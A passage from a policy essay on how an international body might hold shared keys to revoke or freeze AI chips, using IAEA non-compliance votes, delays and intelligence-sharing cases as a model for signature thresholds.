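The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) works by consent, as Ansari points out, and cannot shut down a nuclear plant remotely. But it has a written procedure for turning technical evidence into an accusation. Inspectors report a suspected breach to the director general, who passes the report to a Board of Governors from 35 countries. The Board decides whether the country has failed to comply with its safeguards agreement, the treaty that lets inspectors check its nuclear material. If so, the Board calls on the country to comply and reports the breach to the UN Security Council.

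A finding needs a majority of the members who vote for or against it, so abstentions don't count. A signature rule would count them as refusals, which would have changed some important results:

| Finding of non-compliance | For | Against | Abstained | Share of the whole Board in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, September 2005 | 22 | 1 | 12 | 63% |
| Syria, June 2011 | 17 | 6 | 11 | 49% |
| Iran, June 2025 | 19 | 3 | 11 | 54% |

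A three-of-five rule applied to the whole Board would require 21 votes, and only the 2005 finding would have passed. None would have reached the 28 votes required by a four-of-five rule. Some members might have voted differently if abstaining had amounted to a refusal. Even so, many governments seem to prefer not to take sides, and a chip body would have to decide how to count their abstentions.

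The IAEA's findings can also take years. An Iranian opposition group revealed the enrichment site at Natanz in August 2002. The Board found Iran in non-compliance three years later, and the first UN sanctions followed in December 2006. Part of the delay was deliberate, because Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran and an earlier finding could have ended the talks. A body considering diverted GPUs would face similar requests to wait, and the chips could be out of date before it decided.

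Some of the delay in Syria's case came from secrecy. Israel bombed a suspected reactor there in September 2007, but the United States did not give the IAEA its intelligence until April 2008. Inspectors never saw the intact building, and the Board did not make its finding until more than three years after the briefing. By contrast, the United States showed the Board satellite images of North Korean sites in February 1993, and the Board found North Korea in non-compliance on 1 April.

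Aarne and Petrie expect intelligence agencies to hunt for hidden chips and report to the international body, as they do with nuclear material. A satellite image of a building is easier to share than the name of an informant in a smuggling ring, especially if China has a seat on that body. If BIS withheld its evidence, the other key-holders would have to sign without seeing it, and their signatures would add little protection for the chip's owner.

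Still, an outsider can catch mistakes that an accuser has little reason to look for. Early in 2003 the United States gave the IAEA documents that seemed to show Iraq trying to buy uranium from Niger. The agency soon established that they were forged and told the Security Council on 7 March. A chip body could likewise expose a faked shipping record, which BIS need not show to anyone outside the government before it lists a company. But the United States invaded Iraq within two weeks of the IAEA's statement, so an independent finding may not restrain a powerful member that has already decided to act.

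### Whose rules the body would enforce

Importing countries would have good reasons to accept a neutral body. China's objections to the H20 stemmed partly from fear that Americans could control the chip remotely, and a shared key would partly address that fear. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that reliable location checks could let companies keep selling to countries that might otherwise face new export controls. A government in Southeast Asia might accept the body's authority in return for a steadier supply of chips.

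Neutral members would still need a common rule for when to revoke a chip's identity. The export terms that matter most for AI chips are American and mainly aimed at China. China would not agree to revoke a GPU's identity on the grounds that it had reached Shenzhen, and India might regard the same GPU as lawfully bought. The flexHEG and superintelligence proposals avoid this problem by assuming that the major powers share a fear of dangerous AI.

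Without that shared fear, a body could probably agree only on narrower cases, such as stolen chips, copied keys, and chips in North Korea, since a UN resolution of December 2017 bans shipments of machinery and electrical equipment there. BIS and Nvidia would still handle suspicions like those about Megaspeed.

Getting rival governments to agree quickly is another difficulty. Sastry and colleagues think that disabling chips remotely may be warranted only when the expected harm is extremely high, and that it should focus on situations where fast enforcement is especially valuable. Those are the situations in which rival governments would find quick agreement hardest. The body could set different signature thresholds for different actions, as *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes for firmware updates. A seven-day hold might need two signatures and a permanent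 revocation four. A mistaken seven-day hold on the 600 chips would cost their owner about $200,000. The rules would have to limit repeat holds, or two hostile governments could keep a company's chips frozen indefinitely.

The United States would keep its existing powers unless Congress gave them up. BIS could still write to Nvidia about particular serial numbers, and the body could not stop Nvidia from complying. Aarne and Petrie concede that countries able to make their own chips could leave a flexHEG agreement gradually by producing accelerators without the mechanism, though the others would have time to respond. The United States could bypass the agreement for GPUs already in data centres without leaving it, because an American company would still own the keys used to verify their identity.
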